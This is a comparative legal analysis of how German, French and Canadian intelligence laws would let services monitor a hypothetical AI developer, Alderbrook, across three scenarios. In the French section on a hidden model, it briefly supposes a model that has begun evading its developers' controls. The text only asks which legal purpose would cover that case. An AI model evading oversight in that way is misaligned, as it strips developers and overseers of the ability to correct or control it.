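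The rule also explains why the BfV may start watching people earlier than the police can. In its judgment of 26 April 2022 on Bavaria's domestic security law (1 BvR 1619/17), the Constitutional Court held that lighter conditions for collecting data are justified in principle because a domestic security agency has no operational powers of its own. The agency cannot itself act on the data it collects, so being in its secret files is less dangerous.

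The reform's *active measures* depart from this bargain. Under section 60 of the July draft, the BfV may interfere with objects that someone is using or will use for a threat, and with goods that someone intends to export as part of a threat. It may not use force against people, and it must normally leave the action to another authority if one can take it. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, told the Bundestag that if someone planned a bombing, for example, the BfV should be able to defuse, swap or tamper with the explosives (Hausding).

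The wording covers much more than bombs. Görlitz points out that an "object" can be data, software or an online platform, that it need not belong to anyone involved in the threat, and that the listed measures are only examples. Only the drafters' notes, not the text of the law, confine the measures to those responsible for the threat. Suppose a foreign service opens an ordinary paid account with Alderbrook and uses the company's public model to write malware. On Görlitz's reading, the model would then be software used for a threat, and the BfV could interfere with it on Alderbrook's servers. Alderbrook would probably close the account if asked. The government could make this point in reply, but it is a reason for the law to require the BfV to ask first.

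Görlitz also argues that an agency with active powers can no longer rely on the lighter conditions, so all the BfV's surveillance powers need a new justification. The drafters regard the measures as a minor supplement that preserves the character of intelligence work. The court's reasoning supports Görlitz, though how strongly depends on the measure. The power to swap a bomb that the police cannot reach in time hardly changes how observation affects people, but an open-ended power over data and software changes it considerably, because the agency could alter the files of those it observes.

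Rath reports that the far-right AfD and the Left Party both warned in parliament of a new "secret police". The detectives' association BDK worries that if the BfV stops an attack but destroys the traces, nobody will be able to identify the attackers, and several agencies with similar powers will argue over which of them was responsible. The cabinet's August bill still kept active measures for the BfV, according to Großwald.

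### The 2022 thresholds and the new grades of threat

GFF had organised the complaint against the Bavarian law, and the federal reform has to meet the conditions the court set in that case. Before using a secret method, a domestic security service needs sufficient factual indications that there is an endeavour worth observing and that the individual case calls for this particular method. It may not use secret methods against third parties merely because they are loosely connected to the matter.

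The court does not allow this lower threshold for the most intrusive methods. A service may bug a home or covertly search a computer only if there is an urgent danger, or at least a *concretised danger*, meaning that facts already point to a foreseeable kind of harm and to the people who may cause it. Even then, the service may act only if the police could not do so properly or in time.

The July draft turns these conditions into grades. A threat needs *considerable observation* if there are factual indications that it could impair the interests the BfV protects. The draft treats this as proven whenever people commit crimes in pursuit of the threat's aims, even minor ones such as putting up stickers. Görlitz notes that the court objected to such irrebuttable presumptions in a 2024 decision on the law in Hesse. Other signs that a threat meets this grade include a group's capacity for action,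 its influence on society and systematic concealment. The higher grade, *especially considerable observation*, excludes movements that pursue their aims by purely legal means.

Concealment is an awkward sign of danger in an AI developer, because a careful laboratory encrypts its files, bars some project teams from talking to each other, and makes its staff sign confidentiality agreements. It does much of this to keep foreign spies out. Görlitz objects to treating such self-protection as a mark of danger, and the court noted in 2022 that critics had raised the same problem with IT security. For Alderbrook, the sign is harmless as long as no threat exists, because it only helps to assess how serious an existing threat is.

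The lower grade is enough for many methods, including connecting to private and public video cameras, reading computers that are not private, and running automated analysis over the personal data the BfV already stores. Private devices have stronger protection. The BfV would for the first time be allowed to search them covertly and in full, but only when the police cannot act. As in the new BND Act, many work computers fall under the lower grade, and so would a laboratory's training cluster. Görlitz wants the higher grade to cover sensitive professional and business information as well. This would protect unpublished research without requiring a court to find that the machine holding it also contains details of someone's private life.

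### Which companies must answer

The BfV can also make certain companies supply information. Sections 11 to 15 of its draft Act contain these duties, and sections 12 to 16 of the draft BND Act contain largely parallel ones. BDI's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026) stresses that the duties fall on particular providers, not business in general.

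| Class of company in the July draft | Does Alderbrook belong to it? | What a service could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications providers | No, if it only trains and sells models | Customer and connection data, and help with interception |
| Digital services | Probably, if it offers a chatbot or online access to its models | Data on customers and on how they use the service, including content |
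| Companies that let others use their computer systems, such as hosting and cloud providers | Probably, if customers run models on its servers | Technical traces of a cyberattack and copies of parts of the system |
| Postal, payment, transport and logistics companies, and carmakers | No, but they may hold records about it | Records of their own customers and services |
| Operators of cameras in places open to the public | Only if its cameras cover such a place | Live pictures and stored recordings |

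It is unclear which companies fall into the digital class. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, objects in its submission *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026) that the draft does not define "digital services" precisely. Companies cannot tell whether the term covers cloud infrastructure, hosting, IT security firms or businesses that merely process data for others. EU law generally uses the term for services supplied electronically, at a distance, at the customer's request and normally for payment. A chatbot easily fits this description, but training a model and delivering it on a disk does not.

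If Alderbrook is a digital service, the BfV could demand the "contents of uses". For an AI company, these would naturally include the model's answers and what customers type, such as contracts, source code and questions about their health. Bitkom objects that the draft treats such content much like a subscriber's name and address, without protection comparable to the secrecy of telecommunications. It asks that these demands require independent approval beforehand and be limited to especially serious threats. The objection is stronger for chatbots, because people tell them things they would once have put in a private letter.

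Section 12, on cyberattacks, applies to any company that commercially lets others use its computer systems and has a branch in Germany or provides services there. The BfV may ask for information about the attackers' infrastructure, malicious programs, log data and connected traces. It may also demand a copy of "parts" of the system. Bitkom considers that word far too vague for servers that many customers share.

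These rules treat a developer's research differently from its customers' data. The duty on digital services concerns customers and their use of the service, so the BfV could not use it to demand a training schedule, an internal benchmark or the weights of an unreleased model. The BfV could obtain them under section 12 if they were on a machine that attackers had passed through, because a copy of that machine would include everything on it. The demand would still have to be for evidence of an attack, so a BfV officer could not use section 12 to ask how good the developer's next model is.

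Both associations want the law to distinguish between a company's own data and data it processes for others. BDI would limit requests to information that the company itself has the legal right to control, and Bitkom would have the services approach the owner of the data before the processor. The change would help a developer that rents its computing power, because a service could less easily get the developer's files from the cloud company. It would not help protect research that Alderbrook keeps in its own data centre, because Alderbrook clearly has the right to control that research.

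A company that refuses a valid request faces penalty payments of up to €1 million, and the authorities may shut down all or part of its operations. Section 13(7) of the BfV draft also bars court action against certain requests until the service has informed the person under investigation. If the investigation stays secret for years, the company may have to wait that long to argue that the request was excessive. Bitkom wants providers to have an immediate right to object, or at least to be able to bring the request before the Independent Control Council.

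### Covert entry into a provider's systems

Section 24 of the BfV draft is the counterpart to the BND's power to read the traces of an attack directly from computer systems. BDI and Bitkom accept that this may be necessary but want it to be a last resort. They want the service to analyse stored logs or ask the operator for help first, and to consult the operator before touching a live system unless doing so would defeat the purpose of the measure. They mainly fear technical accidents, because an intrusion into a shared system can disrupt customers unconnected to the case.

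A more disputed proposal would let the service covertly enter a telecommunications provider's systems if a foreign company controls the provider. A request to such a provider may reach the parent company abroad, and through it a foreign government, which would then know whom the service is watching. The objection is that foreign ownership is not evidence of wrongdoing, and that the people whose messages cross the network have the same rights whoever owns it. It is unconfirmed whether the adopted law includes this power.

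The power would not apply to Alderbrook, which has German owners and does not run a telecommunications network. As part of Cohere's group, Aleph Alpha would be closer to being covered, but selling language models would not make it a telecommunications provider.

### What changed between July and November

The cabinet made few concessions to industry when it revised the bill. When ministers adopted it in August, Bitkom said that it still extended companies' duties to inform and assist the services, especially in the digital sector. The association had one reason to be satisfied with the July draft, because it contained no general duty to decrypt messages or build backdoors into products.

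The governing parties' November amendments improved the protection of people with a professional duty of confidentiality and slightly strengthened oversight. The BfV may use particular Federal Police cameras but not the whole network at once, and it gets no access to the force's biometric recognition. These changes meet some civil-liberties objections, but Leisegang and Biselli still expect the law to come before the Constitutional Court soon. The amendments do not settle the industry's question of which companies have to answer, and the July wording on company duties may also have changed.

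### Alderbrook and the BfV

The BfV would have to refuse Request 1. Alderbrook has no political aim, works for no foreign power and has done nothing to threaten the constitution. Without a threat, the BfV may not demand records from Alderbrook's bank to see what the company spends on chips, or recruit an employee as a secret source. The reform does not change this, because the new grades and duties all depend on a threat.

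The BfV could still learn about a company's AI by buying it. Section 37 of the draft lets the service use AI to analyse its data and contains a rule favouring European suppliers. Görlitz cites a press report that the BfV licensed ArgonOS, a program from the French company ChapsVision, in 2026. She wants the law to require checks of the source code, or of how such software works, before its first use and after updates. If Alderbrook bid for a contract on those terms, BfV engineers would get to know the product on offer quite well, but they would not see the models Alderbrook keeps to itself unless it chose to show them.

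Request 2 is ordinary work for the BfV. A foreign state that steals model weights through hackers or a recruited employee is spying, and the BfV may follow that state's officers in Germany and the employee who helps them. The July draft might also let the BfV watch the employee's colleagues, since it permits secret methods against people "in connection with" a threat if the BfV has reason to expect useful information. In a research team of ten, nearly everyone has some connection with the suspect. Görlitz considers this power broader than the 2022 judgment allows.

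If Alderbrook hosts models for customers, the BfV could also use section 12 to demand logs and copies of the affected systems. The draft requires the BfV to delete what it does not need, unless deletion would take unreasonable effort. Sorting a large copy of a training system could well take that much effort, so the BfV might keep some of Alderbrook's research after the case is closed. According to Görlitz, the draft allows the BfV to reuse stored personal data for almost any of its own tasks, including to train AI. Reporting to ministers on a company's technical progress is not one of those tasks. The law is less clear on weights and test results that contain no personal data, and the firm rules Bitkom demands on purpose, deletion and onward transfer would close this gap.

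Active measures could help the victim. If the employee were about to carry the weights out of the country on a drive, the BfV might corrupt the files or swap the drive, much as Dobrindt wants it to do with explosives. The thief would deliver something worthless and might not notice for some time. If the police could seize the drive in time, the BfV would normally have to leave the matter to them.

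Request 3 falls outside the BfV's remit, however alarming the employee's account. Alderbrook's managers are hiding a dangerous model, but they have no political aim and are not acting for a foreign power. The 1990 Act's class of activities that endanger security does not apply, because it covers only activities carried out for a foreign power. If the new law dropped that requirement, the BfV could investigate any chemical plant with a faulty valve, and it would be doing the work of the police and the safety inspectors. Concealment could raise the grade of a threat to the constitution or to the state's security, but it cannot turn a safety problem into such a threat.

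The BfV would pass the employee's warning to the police, who may act against a danger to life whatever its source. The July draft would also let the BfV send personal data to the authorities that supervise trade and business, for any part of their work. Görlitz objects that the Constitutional Court normally requires a concretised danger for such transfers and makes exceptions only for especially hazardous fields, such as weapons and aviation security. If a foreign service had also heard about the hidden model and was trying to steal it, the BfV could then investigate the attempt, and in doing so might find the proof that the employee lacked.

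## France: intelligence for the country's major economic and scientific interests

If ministers in Berlin asked about a German AI company that was not suspected of anything, both German services would have to refuse, because the BND must focus abroad and the BfV can act only on a threat. French law instead lets the services use surveillance to defend and promote a list of national interests, including France's "major economic, industrial and scientific interests". A company that trains frontier models could well count among these interests, but the statute leaves open whether the services may then protect the company or monitor it.

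France was late to put these rules into law. In 1960 the prime minister, by a simple decision, set up the Groupement interministériel de contrôle (GIC) to tap telephones for the services. Parliament did not regulate such tapping by statute until 1991, a year after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against France over wiretaps in criminal cases. In 2013 a parliamentary inquiry proposed a law that would give the services clear missions, more means and firmer limits. The law of 24 July 2015 followed and created an independent commission, the Commission nationale de contrôle des techniques de renseignement (CNCTR), which gives an opinion on each request for surveillance and started work that October. The commission recounts this history in its ten-year review, CNCTR (2025).

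### Seven purposes

A service may use a surveillance technique only within its own mission and for a purpose listed in article L. 811-3 of the Internal Security Code. The list of purposes below follows the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi relatif au renseignement* (2015), the text deputies adopted on 24 June 2015. The CNCTR's review contains the same list.

| Purpose in article L. 811-3 | How an AI developer might come into it |
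|---|---|
| 1. National independence, territorial integrity and defence | The armed forces depend on its models |
| 2. Major foreign-policy interests, international commitments and the prevention of foreign interference | A foreign state steals from it or puts pressure on it |
| 3. Major economic, industrial and scientific interests | Its research is itself such an interest |
| 4. Prevention of terrorism | Terrorists use its models |
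| 5. Prevention of attacks on republican institutions, of the revival of banned groups and of serious collective violence | Its managers plan to subvert an election |
| 6. Prevention of organised crime | A criminal group controls it or uses it |
| 7. Prevention of the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction | Its models help people to build such weapons |

In May 2026 deputies also passed a bill that allows surveillance of people suspected of tax fraud, according to Intelligence Online's *Les fraudeurs fiscaux pourront désormais être surveillés par les services* (2026). LCP's *Loi contre les fraudes* reports that the Constitutional Council upheld most of the resulting law in June. The economic purpose, by contrast, requires no suspicion on its face, so it could cover an AI company that has done nothing wrong.

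### Something to protect or something to watch

The wording gives some support to a minister who wants to monitor a domestic AI developer. The last four purposes all consist of preventing something, while the economic purpose names an interest. The article's opening words cover the "defence and promotion" of the listed interests, and promoting an interest does not require a threat to it. Article L. 811-2 also supports this reading, because under it the services must inform the government about geopolitical and strategic issues as well as threats and risks, and help it anticipate them. How fast the country's leading laboratory is moving towards automated research is a strategic issue in the ordinary sense of the term.

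The drafting history also supports this reading. The 1991 law used protective language, allowing telephone tapping to safeguard "essential elements" of France's scientific and economic potential. The government's bill of March 2015 still referred to "essential" economic and scientific interests. Deputies replaced "essential" with the looser "major" and added industrial interests.

The Constitutional Council's decision 2015-713 DC of 23 July 2015, which reviewed the law before it took effect, weighs against all this. More than sixty deputies had argued that the purposes were too broad and too vague. The Council upheld the list, reasoning that the first four purposes refer to interests already named in article 410-1 of the Criminal Code. That article protects the essential elements of the country's scientific and economic potential, so the cross-reference restored the word "essential", which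 deputies had removed.

More important for Alderbrook, the Council classed all use of these techniques as administrative policing, so they may be used only to preserve public order and prevent offences. Reading a law-abiding company's test results because the prime minister is curious serves neither aim. The *promotion* of economic interests is hard to reconcile with this definition, but the Council left the word in place.

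The services' missions also lean towards protection. The 2014 decree that created the DGSI, the domestic security service, gave it the task of helping to prevent and punish acts that harm the country's economic, industrial or scientific potential, and an AI laboratory is a potential victim of such acts.

The CNCTR has ruled on requests under this heading for more than ten years, so it must have a working answer, but its doctrine is classified. It publishes extracts in thematic studies. Its review lists twelve such studies between 2017 and 2025, including one on violent extremism and one on organised crime, but none devoted to the economic purpose. Theatrum Belli, a defence website, describes the commission's 2024 report as covering the "protection" of major economic and scientific interests, but this is an outsider's paraphrase and too little to rely on.

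For a French company under no suspicion, the protective reading seems better, because the Council's definition of policing binds the government and the courts, whereas the broad reading relies on how a few words sound. But the DGSE, the foreign intelligence service, could easily rely on the economic purpose to find out what a foreign developer, such as a Californian or Chinese laboratory, is about to release. French law has no counterpart to Germany's ban on collecting data for competitive advantage.

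### One request, from the service to the court

Suppose the DGSI suspects that an engineer at Alderbrook is copying model weights for a foreign state, and wants to search the engineer's laptop remotely. The DGSI cannot authorize the search itself, so it drafts a written request that states the technique, the service, the purpose, the reasons, the duration and the people, places or vehicles concerned. The interior minister, or a close aide with security clearance, signs the request.

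The request then goes to the CNCTR, a commission of nine members: four members of parliament, two from the Council of State (France's highest administrative court), two senior judges from the Court of Cassation and one expert in electronic communications. A single member with a judicial background gives an opinion on an ordinary request within 24 hours. New or serious questions go to a panel, which has 72 hours. If no opinion is issued by the deadline, the law treats it as given. Mazauric, the commission's president since March 2025, told parliament before taking office that its opinions are credible partly because members decide collectively, though the daily volume means that most opinions cannot be strictly collective.

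The prime minister decides whether to grant an authorisation, which normally lasts up to four months, or two for access to a computer, and may renew it. Under the 2015 text, a prime minister who overrode the commission only had to give reasons. Since Parliament changed the law in 2021, the Council of State must rule within 24 hours whenever the prime minister overrides an unfavourable opinion, and the service must wait for the ruling unless the case is urgent.

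The service must record when the operation began and ended and what kind of material it produced. The CNCTR may consult these records at any time. Under the 2015 text, the service must destroy intercepted correspondence after 30 days, most material from computers after 120 days and connection data after four years. For encrypted material, these periods start only at decryption, with an overall limit of six years. If the engineer had encrypted the stolen weights, the DGSI could therefore keep the file for up to six years. The service may keep extracts and transcripts for as long as it needs them for a listed purpose.

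Checking afterwards is harder for computer data than for telephone calls. The commission has long wanted the material that services copy from computers to be stored in one place where it can inspect it. The GIC is building this store at the commission's request, and the project was on schedule in July 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Le gendarme des interceptions marque à la culotte le "hacking" des services* (2026).

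An engineer or company that suspects surveillance can ask the CNCTR to check that any surveillance is lawful, and can then go to a special panel of the Council of State. The judges see the secret file, but the complainant does not. If they find nothing illegal, they say only that, without confirming whether any surveillance took place. If they find a breach, they can cancel the authorisation, order the service to destroy the material and award damages. This is a real remedy for those with grounds to suspect surveillance, but most people under surveillance never have such grounds.

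### How often the commission objects

The CNCTR counted 835,744 requests in its first ten years, about 84,000 a year. The services monitored an average of 22,571 people annually, and more recent figures are somewhat higher. Theatrum Belli, summarising a parliamentary report, gives about 24,300 people for 2024. *25 300 surveillés ou la République Française qui ne croit plus assez* (Katz, 2026), a hostile opinion piece published days after the commission presented its 2025 report, gives 25,300 in its headline.

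The commission rarely issues unfavourable opinions, and their share of all requests fell from 2 percent in 2016 (1,330 opinions) to 0.4 percent in 2025 (447), although it rose to 1.1 percent in 2022. Because the percentages are rounded, the 2025 figures imply between 99,000 and 128,000 requests that year. Even at the lower end, the commission's nine members and 22 staff dealt with an average of more than 270 a day.

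Such a low rate of objection has two plausible explanations. The services may have learned what the commission will accept, and the commission also sends weak requests back with questions, so the services improve or drop some of them before it gives an opinion. Alternatively, a small body with a 24-hour deadline may let too many requests through. The numbers are consistent with both explanations. They also provide little evidence of how the commission would treat a request to spy on a frontier AI developer, because that request would be very different from the routine subscriber checks that make up much of the volume.

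The economic purpose accounts for at most a modest part of this activity. The CNCTR's review charts each purpose's share of requests since 2017 but does not print the percentages. In 2024, terrorism made up 39.3 percent of requests and 30 percent of the people under surveillance, according to Protothema's *More suspects under surveillance in France for terrorism than for organised crime*. The other six purposes, including economic interests, made up the remaining three-fifths of requests.

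### Who gets special protection

The law singles out four occupations: members of parliament, judges and prosecutors, lawyers, and journalists. No service may request surveillance of them because of their work. If a service has some other reason, the full commission must examine the request, and the service must send the commission the transcripts afterwards.

Companies have no comparable protection. A request under the domestic rules can name a person or a place, including Alderbrook's offices. These rules do not distinguish French citizens from foreigners, so being a French company with a French workforce does not give Alderbrook the kind of immunity it has from the BND. It has the same general guarantees as everyone else: a listed purpose, the full procedure and proportionality. Its outside lawyers have the special protection, which covers some of what the company tells them, but its scientists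 do not. The deputies who challenged the law in 2015 wanted this protection extended to university researchers, but the Constitutional Council held that academic independence does not require it.

### What each technique could show about a laboratory

| Technique | What a service could learn at Alderbrook | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Connection data | Who contacts whom, when and from where | Available for all seven purposes |
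| Interception | The content of calls and messages | May extend to a target's circle if there are serious reasons to expect useful information |
| Microphones and cameras in private places | Conversations about unreleased models | Only if no other lawful means would work |
| Access to computers | Files, screens and keystrokes, including test results and weights | Only if no other lawful means would work |
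| Algorithms | Connections that match a pattern, at first without names | Closed to the economic purpose |

Access to computers matters most for an AI developer, because almost all its information is stored on them. The CNCTR's *Annual Report* (2025) records that the services' use of such access more than doubled in five years, and *Renseignement français* (Hessoun, 2026) reports a 136 percent rise in data-capture techniques over four. Targets have moved to encrypted messaging, which makes ordinary interception less productive and a copy of the device's data more valuable. A laboratory that encrypts all its internal traffic would likewise give investigators more reason to access its computers.

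The condition that no other lawful means would work is a significant constraint in an AI case, because the government can ask the company what its model can do. A service could argue convincingly that it had to break in only if the company refused or if asking would warn a suspect.

The procedure covers only techniques as the statute defines them. A DGSI officer who invites an Alderbrook researcher to lunch, or persuades one to report regularly and in secret, uses no such technique, so neither the prime minister nor the CNCTR has to approve. The officer must still act within the service's mission, which is broad.

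### Messages that cross the border

The Constitutional Council struck down the 2015 law's article on international surveillance because Parliament had left the rules on using, keeping and destroying the intercepted material to the government. A second law, of 30 November 2015, replaced the article. It lets the prime minister authorise services to intercept communications that people send or receive abroad, for the same seven purposes. This authorisation can cover whole networks, and a further authorisation lets a service search the intercepted communications for a country, an organisation or a person.

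Protection from this system depends on a person's identifiers. As a rule, a service may not use the system to follow someone with a French telephone number or a comparable French identifier, and must delete exchanges between two French identifiers even if they travelled through another country. The rule has exceptions for some people abroad, such as those who pose a threat to the nation's fundamental interests. In 2018 Parliament added an exception that allows a service, with separate authorisation, to search the intercepted traffic for French identifiers whose users are in France.

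If Alderbrook's head of research writes to a customer in Japan, the letter may end up in DGSE storage, and an analyst following the customer may read it. An analyst who wanted to follow the head of research would need the extra authorisation. The right to complain is also weaker here, because an individual can go to the CNCTR but only the commission can take the case to the Council of State. The commission's own checks depend on the service it oversees. According to Intelligence Online's *Surveillance des communications internationales* (2026), the DGSE supplied the tools the commission uses to examine this traffic.

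### Algorithms and the law of August 2026

In French intelligence law, *algorithm* refers to a technique in which a computer program searches the connection data of everyone on a network for a pattern that the authorisation has defined in advance, such as contact with servers that a foreign hacking group is known to use. When the program finds a match, officials decide whether to identify the person behind it. The Sénat, the upper house, quotes the CNCTR's assurance that this is neither mass surveillance nor automatic decision-making. As the law is written, the decisions are not automatic, but whether the technique is mass surveillance depends on whether one counts a machine's reading of everyone's data as surveillance.

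Parliament allowed intelligence services to use algorithms in 2015, but only against terrorism. In 2021 it let the algorithms process full web addresses, which can reveal the page someone has read. In 2024 it added foreign interference and threats to national defence as an experiment. A 2025 law on drug trafficking would have added organised crime. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital-rights association, asked the Constitutional Council to strike down that extension, among others, and the Council did so on 12 June 2025 (decision 2025-885 DC). It also barred the algorithms from processing web addresses.

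Law 2026-791 of 16 August 2026, which mainly updates the military budget, restores both in a more limited form. Its article 32 rewrites the whole provision on algorithms. Under the promulgated text, *LOI no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026), algorithms may run for purposes 1, 2, 4 and 6, to detect foreign interference, threats to national defence, terrorism, and serious drug or arms trafficking and the laundering of its proceeds. The list omits economic interests, political violence and weapons proliferation. From 1 July 2029, algorithms may run only to detect terrorism, unless Parliament changes the law again.

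The safeguards are tighter than for other techniques. The full commission examines each new algorithm within 30 days, or 45 if it uses web addresses. If no opinion arrives in time, the prime minister may sign the authorisation, but nobody may run the algorithm until the Council of State has ruled. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale clarified that this restriction applies whether or not the algorithm uses web addresses. The prime minister cannot invoke urgency to bypass it. Only a department under the prime minister may operate the algorithm, and it must immediately destroy any data the algorithm does not flag. Identifying a person requires a separate authorisation after another opinion, and the services then have 60 days to use the data. The first authorisation lasts two months, and a request to renew it must include the number of detections and an analysis of their relevance.

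Supporters of the change, including one speaker in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, pointed to the money and adaptability of trafficking groups. Use is small so far. The government told parliament that six algorithms were in service, according to Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026).

The Constitutional Council reviewed the August law in decision 2026-907 DC of 6 August 2026. Article 32, as printed in the Official Journal, shows no sign that the Council removed a passage, so the new purposes and the limited return of web addresses survived. The Council sometimes upholds a provision only on condition that officials interpret it in a certain way, and the printed article would not show such a condition.

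### Other ways into a company under the same law

Two further parts of the August law could give the state more information about an AI developer than any algorithm could, although neither is an intelligence power. Article 13 lets the government place a commissioner, permanently or temporarily, inside a company that holds a defence or security contract. The commissioner checks that the company can deliver and that its strategy will meet the country's defence needs in the long run. They attend board meetings and can demand the technical information the task requires. For a developer that supplies models to the armed forces, that information could reasonably include plans for the next model and the computing power set aside for it.

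The formal limits are strict. Nobody may use the information for another purpose, and the commissioner may pass it only to departments that the same authority has designated. The article neither mentions the intelligence services nor excludes them. A company that refuses to answer risks a fine of at most 1 percent of its turnover, capped at €150,000. A developer worth billions might decide to pay the fine rather than answer.

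Article 35 creates a "state of national security alert". The cabinet can declare it for up to two months in response to a serious and current threat, and only Parliament can extend it. During the alert, the government can require designated companies whose failure would gravely harm the economy, society or national security to report immediately any incident that may interrupt their work. A developer whose models run public services might qualify. But the duty only covers interruptions, so a developer would not have to report that someone had copied its model weights or that a model was far more capable than expected.

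### Request 1: the prime minister wants to know

In France the prime minister both asks for the information and signs the authorisation. The prime minister would only need another minister, probably the interior minister, to submit the formal request, citing purpose 3 as the legal basis. The only remaining checks would be the CNCTR and, after it, the Council of State.

A request to copy the files of a company under no suspicion would count as a new or serious question, so a panel would hear it. The panel would probably object because the request would name no one likely to commit an offence, would do nothing for public order, and would come before the government had tried simply asking Alderbrook. If the prime minister insisted, the Council of State would decide within a day, and its judges would be very unlikely to ignore what the Constitutional Council wrote about policing.

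Even so, this is a prediction about how two institutions would interpret a loose phrase, whereas the German answer follows from the text of the statutes. A government lawyer could argue that frontier AI is now so central to national independence that knowing how advanced it is counts as defending a major interest, and that a company making rapid progress in secret poses a risk even if it means no harm. Article L. 811-3 does not rule out this argument, which would be stronger after a serious accident at another laboratory.

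Meanwhile, the services could answer part of the request without using any intelligence technique. They may follow strategic issues for the government, read public material and talk to anyone willing. A source on Alderbrook's research team could tell the DGSI most of what the prime minister wants to know, and the CNCTR would have no say. It is again unclear whether the DGSI's mission covers recruiting a source inside an innocent French company. The decree that created the DGSI gives it a general task of gathering intelligence on the nation's fundamental interests but frames its work on industry as protection. In Germany, the domestic service's mission would not cover such recruitment.

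### Request 2: the thief and the victim

Foreign theft of model weights falls under two legal purposes, preventing foreign interference and defending major scientific interests. The DGSI can investigate the employee and the foreign officers in France, using the procedure described above, and the DGSE can investigate abroad. Until July 2029, a service could also use an algorithm to search French networks for connections to the attackers' servers. It would have to justify the search as preventing foreign interference, because the law does not allow algorithms for the second purpose. From July 2029, it could no longer use an algorithm against this kind of theft.

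Investigators may also intercept the communications of people in the employee's circle, including colleagues, but only where there are serious reasons to think that the particular person can supply relevant information. Sharing an office with the suspect should not be enough. The DGSI would normally just ask Alderbrook for access to its own systems. French research bodies that handle sensitive technology also have restricted zones, a separate protection meant to prevent this sort of loss.

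The law is less favourable to Alderbrook on what the DGSI may do afterwards with its knowledge of the company's models. Since 2015, the law has allowed extracts and transcripts only for the seven listed purposes. A 2021 amendment made explicit that a service which finds something useful for a different listed purpose may extract it for that purpose as part of its mission. The French test is therefore whether the new use is on the list, whereas the German test is whether the service could have collected the data afresh. This gives the uncertainty about the economic purpose a practical consequence, because the DGSI would already have the benchmark results and would need no new intrusion to report to ministers on the state of a major scientific interest.

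### Request 3: the hidden model

French law treats the two versions of the employee's warning about Alderbrook differently. If the hidden model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, purpose 7, the prevention of proliferation, becomes relevant. The request fails at the BfV because it involves no foreign power or political motive, but purpose 7 requires neither. The Constitutional Council's definition of policing, which is a problem for Request 1, helps here because stopping a mass poisoning is clearly a matter of public order.

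Whether a general-purpose model counts as proliferation is still an open question. The word traditionally refers to the spread of weapons, materials and specialised know-how to states or groups that want them, and Alderbrook has given nothing to anyone. A service would reply that prevention has to come before the spread, and that anyone who steals or rents the model will have the know-how. That seems a fair reading, since the purpose is meant to allow early action, and a CNCTR panel might accept it for a limited measure, such as access to one test server. The panel would want more evidence than one person's undocumented account, and it would ask why the government had not first confronted the company or sought a voluntary test by the national AI evaluation institute.

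If the model has no such ability but has begun to evade its developers' controls, few of the listed purposes could apply, because no weapon, foreign state, terrorist or criminal group is involved. The service would have to argue that a laboratory which loses control of its own system endangers national independence or major scientific interests. The wording allows this reading, but the legislators of 2015 were thinking of people who threaten France's laboratories. A commission that accepted the argument would be creating a purpose for AI safety that Parliament never debated.

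## Canada: a statute that names Canadian corporations as off limits

Canadian law is clearer than French law on whether an intelligence service may monitor a law-abiding AI developer. In France, the answer depends on how officials and judges interpret a few vague words. In Canada, CSIS may investigate anyone, including a Canadian company, if it suspects a threat to the country's security. It may also collect intelligence unrelated to threats, but only about foreigners, and the statute names Canadian corporations among those it may not target in this way. A separate statute places a similar ban on CSE, the signals intelligence agency.

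### Section 12: threats, whoever poses them

Parliament created CSIS in 1984 to take over security intelligence from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). A commission of inquiry had found that RCMP security officers had burned down a barn to prevent a meeting and secretly copied the membership list of the Parti Québécois, a legal political party. The statute therefore closely defined what the new civilian service could investigate.

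Under section 12 of the Government of Canada's *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act* (2024), CSIS collects information about activities that it has reasonable grounds to suspect are threats to the security of Canada, and only as far as strictly necessary. Suspicion is a low standard, but it must rest on facts and concern one of the four kinds of threat that Parliament listed in section 2.

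| Threat in section 2 | When Alderbrook's own conduct would meet it |
|---|---|
| (a) Espionage or sabotage that is against Canada or harms its interests, and support for either | It steals state secrets or wrecks computer systems on purpose |
| (b) Foreign-influenced activities that harm Canada's interests and are clandestine, deceptive or threatening to someone | It secretly serves a foreign state |
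| (c) Serious violence, or the threat of it, for a political, religious or ideological objective | Its managers help to prepare an attack for a cause |
| (d) Covert unlawful acts to undermine the constitutional system of government, or activities intended to lead to its violent overthrow | Its managers use a model to rig an election |

An AI developer is most likely to come within this definition through foreign influence. Cohere, for example, has many foreign investors, but foreign money alone is not a threat under limb (b), which also requires harm to Canada's interests and at least one of secrecy, deception or a threat to a person. A developer could well meet all these conditions if it took money from a foreign government's fund and hid what it had promised in return. CSIS could then investigate the developer itself, even if it is Canadian, because section 12 does not exempt Canadians.

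The other limbs depend on what people are trying to do. Sabotage normally means deliberate damage, so a model that disabled a hospital's network by accident would not bring its developer under limb (a). Limb (c) requires a cause as well as violence. Limb (d) requires an attempt to undermine or overthrow the system of government, and wanting great influence over that system falls far short of this. The definition also excludes lawful advocacy, protest and dissent unless they accompany one of the listed threats, so Alderbrook may campaign fiercely against AI regulation. No limb mentions technology, the economy or public safety, and nothing Alderbrook does as an ordinary developer meets any limb.

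In an archived 2006 description of its powers, CSIS said that information collected under section 12 must concern people or organisations suspected of threatening activities. The statute is slightly wider because it refers to the activities themselves. If a spy has accessed a company's servers, the company's logs are information about the spy's activities, even though nobody suspects the company.

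### Section 16: foreign intelligence, but not about Canadians

Canada has no counterpart to the BND or the DGSE that sends officers abroad to recruit sources, but CSIS collects some foreign intelligence inside the country. Under section 16, it may help the Minister of National Defence or the Minister of Foreign Affairs learn about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign states and foreign persons. The subject must relate to Canada's defence or international affairs but need not involve a threat. One of those ministers must personally request this help in writing, and the Minister of Public Safety, who is responsible for CSIS, must personally consent in writing.

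Ministers could use this power to find out what a Chinese AI laboratory was planning if its executive visited Toronto, but they could not use it to learn Alderbrook's plans. Section 16, as published by the Government of Canada, excludes citizens, permanent residents and "a corporation incorporated by or under an Act of Parliament" or of a provincial legislature from the people whom CSIS may learn about. A further subsection bars CSIS from directing its assistance at any of them.

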